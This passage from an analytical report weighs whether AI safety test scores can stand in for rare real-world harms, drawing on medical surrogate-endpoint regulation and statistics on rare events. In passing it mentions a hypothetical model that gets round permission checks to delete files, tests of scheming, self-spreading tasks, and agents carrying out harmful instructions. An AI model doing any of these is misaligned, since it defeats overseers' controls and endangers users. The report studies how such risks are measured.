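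Each version would produce 0.2 harms on average. In about two thirds of the comparisons, neither version would produce any, and the estimated effect would be zero whatever the true effect was. In most of the others, one version would produce a single harm and the other none. The rate would then appear to change by 5 per million, about 15 times the typical true change. Ratios don't help, because a relative risk is zero or infinite when one group has no events, as *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* explains.

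The true effects in this example have a variance of about 0.11 (in squared harms per million), and chance adds about 10, so only about 1% of the variation in the measured effects is real. The R-squared in these data would average about 0.06 if the test predicted the true effects perfectly and about 0.05 if it were useless. Subtracting the variance due to chance doesn't solve the problem, because with 20 comparisons the observed variance is uncertain by several units, which is dozens of times the variance of the true effects.

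More conversations would help, but a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. The table extends the earlier calculation for 200 changes, in which half of the variation in measured effects is real.

| Harm rate | Conversations per version | Total for 200 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 24 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 million | 720 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 18 million | 7.2 billion |
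| 1 in 10 million | 180 million | 72 billion |

The largest companies may have 7.2 billion conversations, but grading them would be expensive, and the grader would need to be extremely precise. If it wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless conversations, about ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms, and people would have to check every flag.

A more serious obstacle is that those 7.2 billion conversations would contain about 7,200 harms. A company might accept that many mild errors while it collected data, but nobody would wait for thousands of catastrophes in order to validate a test meant to prevent them.

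### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling situations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. Suppose a harm occurs in 10 of every million conversations, and nine of those ten are among the 1% of conversations about drug doses. A random sample of 100,000 would contain one harm on average. If the developer instead samples 50,000 conversations about doses and 50,000 others, the first group will contain about 45 harms and the second probably none. Weighting the first group by its true share of 1% gives an estimate of 0.01 × 45/50,000, or 9 per million, close to the true rate of 10.

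This makes the estimate for a known risk much more precise and could help a developer measure how a change affects that risk. But the rule of three still applies to the other conversations. Finding no harm in 50,000 of them leaves an upper bound of 60 per million, six times the true rate for all conversations combined. If a new model caused harm somewhere unexpected, it could easily go unnoticed.

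How much targeted testing reduces the number of trials depends on how concentrated the failures are. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million random trials. In arithmetic word problems, the paper found that failures clustered in a few inputs. On one type of problem, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Concentrating on failure-prone inputs reduced the number of trials by a factor of up to 156. However, the study left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study, and very rare harms would fall into that group.

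A model's answers to a single prompt also vary, and researchers can oversample the harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

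An ordinary rewording of a request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. The model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million attempts, but it gave one to a reworded version 19% of the time. A precise rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will give harmful answers across a whole deployment domain.

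Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the rates of events as rare as one in a billion, though only in small models and for simple events whose true rates they could check. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average. That is impressive for such rare events but much too imprecise to detect a change of a third in the rate. Yang and colleagues also describe "under-coverage", in which the altered model seldom produces the event in some of the ways it can happen. Most estimates will then be too low, and an occasional one may be far too high.

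### Near misses and precursors

Researchers can also estimate the rate of a rare event in steps. Suppose one answer in ten is longer than 1,000 words, one in ten of those is longer than 3,000, and one in ten of those is longer than 10,000. Multiplying the three fractions gives a rate of 1 in 1,000 for answers longer than 10,000 words. Each step needs only a few hundred samples, provided the researchers can generate more prompts like those whose answers passed the previous threshold. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) to measure excessively long and repetitive answers, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts artificially, and caution that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

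Length is an easy case because it has a continuous scale. Many serious harms don't, but a developer could still count near misses, such as attempted file deletions that a permission check blocked. Near misses might be common enough to validate a test against. However, a system change could affect near misses and completed harms differently. If a new version were better at getting round permission checks, blocked attempts would fall while deletions rose.

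For a harm that takes several steps, developers can test each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models attempted a four-step task related to an AI system's ability to spread by itself. Testers started each model ten times from a prepared position at every step, and all 40 runs failed.

What those failures show depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a mistake. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at single steps. If it keeps its progress, we can say the same for only 10 attempts.

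Both figures assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than from the prepared position. The test doesn't check this assumption, and it can matter a great deal. Suppose each of two steps succeeds 1% of the time, and the agent attempts each step once. It will complete both steps once in 10,000 tries if the successes are independent, but once in 100 if the same hidden condition makes both succeed.

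A precursor is thus another surrogate that needs validation, and Apollo Research's early-warning tests for scheming show that a plausible precursor can predict poorly. The rare harm happens too seldom to validate a precursor against it, and using a milder, more common harm instead means assuming that the same relation holds for the severe one.

The CAST investigators could tell that extra heartbeats were a misleading surrogate for the risk of death because their trial recorded 78 deaths. If a harm has never happened, an AI developer has no cases to check a safety test against.

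## What regulators ask of a surrogate, and what AI safety tests could offer

Medical regulators often have to decide on a drug before anyone has fully validated the surrogate used in its trials. They therefore grade surrogates by the evidence behind them and attach conditions to the weaker ones.

### The FDA's three classes

The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* sorts surrogates into three classes. Researchers are still evaluating whether a candidate surrogate predicts any benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale from disease biology or population studies, but too little clinical data to count as validated. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit.

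A company can win ordinary approval for a drug with a validated surrogate. If the surrogate is only reasonably likely to work, the company can seek accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 for drugs against serious diseases. It must then run a confirmatory trial. No numerical threshold separates the two classes of surrogate. Citeline's *'No Simple Formula'* describes a meeting at which Peter Stein, who directed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, tried to explain how the agency decides that a surrogate is reasonably likely to work. Some panellists asked for more transparency.

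In its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the FDA lists surrogates by disease, patient group and type of drug, and warns companies not to assume that a surrogate accepted in one setting will suit another. Blood pressure is listed for hypertension drugs of any mechanism. Amyloid is still listed despite the dispute over aducanumab, but only for accelerated approval of one type of drug.

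The FDA attaches an unusual condition to bone density, accepting it as the main outcome in trials of osteoporosis drugs for men only after the drug has been effective against new spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Fluoride would have failed this condition because it made bones denser without preventing spinal fractures. An AI developer could similarly measure how a change to a system affects real harm in one domain before relying on test scores to judge the same change in similar domains.

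The FDA updates the table every six months and leaves out any surrogate that supported accelerated approval if confirmatory trials later failed to show the expected benefit.

### How often later trials confirmed a benefit

Cancer drugs account for most accelerated approvals, and their record is mixed. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reports on a study of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one use. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still unresolved after 6.3 years. According to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024), only about 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years. The FDA must therefore have converted at least nine without confirmatory evidence of clinical benefit.

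One reason is that companies often confirm a surrogate result with another surrogate. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found this in more than half of accelerated approvals. Some of those drugs may well prolong life, but the confirmatory trials couldn't show it.

Naci and colleagues also estimated how early access affected Medicare patients. Of about 179,000 who received a cancer drug under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, 45% took it for a use in which it has been shown to prolong survival, and 17% for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the estimated years of life gained. Approving drugs on surrogates did a lot of good in a few cases, which waiting for survival data would have delayed.

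*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA converted to full approval, and found that confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs. Patients and doctors should therefore treat a late trial as a warning sign.

*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the drug company Genentech and Tufts Medical Center, gives a more favourable assessment. Patients with solid tumours did better on most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied than on existing treatments. But the study compared outcomes in ordinary care, so the patients who received the new drugs may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

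The duty to confirm doesn't cover every approval that relies on a surrogate. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most adult cancer approvals over two decades were regular approvals that relied on surrogates to extend a drug to further uses.

### Levels of evidence in practice

Agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a drug tend to be more sceptical of surrogates than the FDA. Many use Ciani and colleagues' three levels of evidence, described earlier, of which level 1 is the strongest. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) applied these levels to cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales. Of 47 appraisals published between February 2022 and May 2023, 18 used surrogates, with a total of 37 surrogates among them.

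| Level | Evidence in medicine | Surrogates in the NICE appraisals | Equivalent for an AI safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome across randomised trials | 11, with evidence from randomised trials | Changes in the score predict changes in real harm across many system changes |
| 2 | The surrogate and the outcome go together in patients | 7, with observational studies | Conversations with worse scores lead to harm more often |
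| 3 | Biology gives a reason to expect a link | 12, with clinical opinion | The test involves the behaviour that causes the harm |
| None | – | 7 | A score with no stated link to harm |

(Clinical opinion matches level 3 only roughly.)

Finding the level is the first step in the framework. An agency should then check how strong the association is and use it to predict the effect on the outcome. The appraisals gave a measure of association for only 6 of the 37 surrogates and quantified the relation between surrogate and outcome for only 2. One of those two illustrates how this should work, since an earlier analysis had put the surrogate threshold effect for recurrence-free survival at a hazard ratio of 0.77 and the drug achieved 0.57, well below that.

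NICE recommended 15 of the 18 drugs for routine use and 2 more for a special cancer fund. It approved cancer drugs in general at about the same rate. NICE also weighs price and other evidence, so it may have noticed the gaps and approved the drugs anyway. In most cases the company used a surrogate because its survival data were immature.

### The European cut-off of 0.85

Since January 2025, European Union countries have jointly assessed the clinical evidence for some new medicines. Johns, Andrade and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Joint Clinical Assessment* that the methods guidance calls for a meta-analysis of several randomised trials, with a correlation of at least 0.85 between the surrogate and the clinical outcome. This requirement follows the position of IQWiG, a German assessment institute. Taylor and colleagues convert the correlation threshold to a trial-level R-squared of at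 least 0.72. They add that the precision of the predictions also matters under the guidance, and that agencies worldwide have not agreed on a minimum.

Correlation and R-squared are easy to confuse. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem, 2026) describes an R-squared of 0.85 as the usual sign of a strong surrogate, which would require a correlation of 0.92. A systematic review that Manyara and colleagues cite found that only 23% of cancer surrogates had a correlation of even 0.85 with overall survival, while 52% had 0.7 or less.

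Of the cancer surrogates described earlier, disease-free survival in early colorectal cancer meets the standard and progression-free survival in leukaemia does not. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival passes or fails depending on whether the analysis includes one trial of 150 patients.

An AI developer would need a long record to meet the same threshold convincingly. If the true correlation were 0.92, the developer would typically need data on about 38 system changes, all measured without noise, before the lower end of the 95% confidence interval reached 0.85. OpenAI's published comparison of test results with live behaviour covers three releases.

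A surrogate's usefulness doesn't jump at 0.85, though. In Schultzberg's customer support example, with an R-squared of 0.6, the company could decide 20% of changes without a live experiment. Raising the R-squared to 0.72 would increase that to about 28%. A surrogate threshold effect is more useful to a developer than a fixed cut-off because it accounts for how much each change moved the score.

### The objection from rare diseases and new drugs

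Johns and colleagues, who work for the drug company AstraZeneca, object that some surrogates may never meet a strict cut-off. Evidence takes time to develop, confounding can obscure the relation between surrogate and outcome, and a drug that works in a new way may have no comparable trials. In a rare disease there may never be enough trials, so a strict rule could penalise patients who already have few treatments. Johns and colleagues prefer to rely partly on economic models, which extrapolate beyond the trial data.

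The shortage of trials is a real difficulty, but it doesn't make a surrogate more accurate. Relying on an old surrogate can also be most dangerous when a drug has a new mechanism, as torcetrapib showed. The shortage is a good reason to sometimes approve a drug without a validated surrogate, but not to call the surrogate validated.

Regulators can make that distinction. In Germany, a company may present results on an unvalidated surrogate, but the authorities accept them as proof of added benefit only if the effect passes a surrogate threshold. The FDA's accelerated approval is another compromise. Some slow diseases also yield enough evidence. Kidney failure can take 10 to 20 years to develop, yet the kidney surrogate described earlier rests on 66 randomised trials.

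New AI models resemble new drugs for rare diseases because few are released, and each may work differently from the last. Prompt edits are more like blood pressure pills because a large company can test hundreds of edits.

### What researchers have to disclose

Two checklists ask for something easier than validation, which is to be open about how much of it exists. SPIRIT-Surrogate covers the protocol that researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-Surrogate covers the report afterwards. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describe how they developed both through surveys of about 200 people from 30 countries and a final consensus meeting. Between them, the checklists ask researchers to state:

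- that the main outcome is a surrogate, and which target outcome it replaces
- why they used a surrogate, and which others they considered
- what evidence supports it for this treatment, disease and population, or that no such evidence exists
- whether the trial is large enough to detect an effect that would predict a real benefit
- whether the trial is large and long enough to reveal harms
- how they plan to verify the result on the target outcome
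- whether they told participants that the trial would measure a surrogate
- whether other researchers can use the data

Researchers have to list the alternative surrogates because they could otherwise pick whichever one makes the treatment look best. The item about telling participants seems to be the most neglected. Manyara and colleagues couldn't find a published example of it and had to adapt one.

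Neither checklist requires researchers to change a trial or validate anything. An AI developer could answer nearly all the same questions in a model's safety document today, even if many of the answers were "none".

### What safety benchmarks say about real harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks, of which 81% test only for known risks chosen in advance and 79% rely mainly on pass or failure rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the distinction. About two thirds test single exchanges instead of longer conversations.

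The reviewers found that 38% of the benchmarks tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. This is much easier than predicting harm, since a test can use an official definition of dangerous advice without showing how often users receive it. Few benchmarks try to calibrate their scores against anything outside the test. The reviewers name one exception, MEDFAIR, which links fairness measures to established measures of clinical performance. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

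The reviewers suggest bringing scores closer to real risk by multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common that request is in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content. In WildChat's public conversations, self-harm accounts for 0.05% of requests and sexual content for 5.93%. The estimated exposure is therefore about 1 self-harm failure and about 900 sexual-content failures per 100,000 requests of all kinds. (The review gives 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) Weighting by frequency widens the gap between the two categories from a factor of about seven to a factor of about 800.

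This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't validate the test. It assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, and a validation study would have to check that assumption.

### What a claim of substitution would have to state

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require AI developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts checking the justifications. A developer that couldn't justify its assumptions would have to stop development. The paper focuses mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities, where a test task is a valid proxy only if a model that fails it would also fail at the dangerous task.

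A developer who wants core tests to replace testing in a domain makes a different assumption, that changes in core test scores predict changes in harm in that domain. The table applies the medical standards to that assumption, using an invented health chatbot. It is an illustration, not an existing rule.

| Item | What the developer would state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The harm, and who judges it | Dangerous advice per 100,000 conversations; doctors check every answer flagged by a grader that the core tests don't use |
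| Domain | Users, tools and stakes | Adults asking a public chatbot for health advice in English, with no access to medical records |
| Class of system changes | What the claim covers and excludes | Edits to the standing instructions; no new models, fine-tunes or tools |
| Past releases | How many, and how the developer measured their effects | 200 edits, each with an A/B test |
| Corrected R-squared | The estimate, its interval and the raw figure | 0.60 (0.36 to 0.87); 0.24 before correction for noise |
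| Threshold | The change in score needed, and the accepted risk of error | At least 1.5 fewer failures per 100 test prompts, for at most a 10% chance that harm does not fall |
| Audits after release | How many changes, and what would end the claim | A random 40% of released edits; the claim lapses if predictions miss more often than stated |

The example assumes that edits have an average effect of zero on both the test score and real harm, but typically shift the score by 1 point (standard error 0.5) and harm by 10 cases per 100,000 (standard error 10). Under these assumptions, only about 9% of edits would clear the threshold.

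Most edits aren't meant to reduce harm, however, and the developer mainly wants to know that they don't increase it much. Suppose the developer accepts at most a 10% chance that harm rises by more than 10 cases per 100,000. Without a test, any edit would have a 16% chance of doing that. If the edit leaves the test score unchanged, the chance falls to about 8%, and the developer could release the edit. But if the true R-squared were 0.36, the bottom of the interval, the chance would be 12%, so a developer who saw only the central estimate wouldn't know that the risk might be over the limit.

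The medical checklists suggest a few additions. The developer should name the other tests it considered, say whether it trained the system on anything resembling the core tests, and list the harms that the claim doesn't cover. It should also include changes it rejected, or explain how leaving them out affects the estimate. An outside reviewer could check the arithmetic with only the table of effects behind the R-squared, but would need at least a sample of the private conversations to check the outcome labels.

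### Where current tests stand

Current core tests are candidate surrogates by the FDA's standards, and none has the trial-level evidence that a validated surrogate needs. Challenging Prompts, the OpenAI tests with the most public data, predicted the direction of large changes in live behaviour about as well as chance.

Whether any test qualifies as reasonably likely is harder to decide. OpenAI's set of mental health prompts is probably the strongest candidate, because it matches the outcome so closely. After one update, failures fell sharply both on the test prompts and in live conversations. But this evidence comes from a single update, and Challenging Prompts also matched its outcomes closely without predicting them well. A few more updates with similar results would make a good argument for calling the mental health test reasonably likely, but only for mental health conversations.

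General tests are weaker candidates as surrogates for behaviour in other domains. It is hard to give even a level 3 reason why a test of refusals should predict dosing errors. Models that recognised harmful instructions in a question-and-answer test often carried them out when acting as agents. Apollo Research's early-warning tests for scheming had a plausible rationale, but did poorly when the researchers compared them with tests of scheming itself. OpenAI's replays of real conversations fall outside the classes because they sample the outcome itself.

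If a test did become reasonably likely to predict real harm, a developer could copy accelerated approval by releasing a change based on its test score and measuring real harm by a fixed date. The record of cancer drugs approved this way suggests naming the outcome in advance, refusing to accept another test as confirmation, and treating a delay in measuring the outcome as a bad sign. Software has an advantage over drugs because a developer can often measure a common harm within weeks and restore the old version almost at once. The approach would not work for a harm so severe that even one case is unacceptable, because confirmation depends on counting cases after release.
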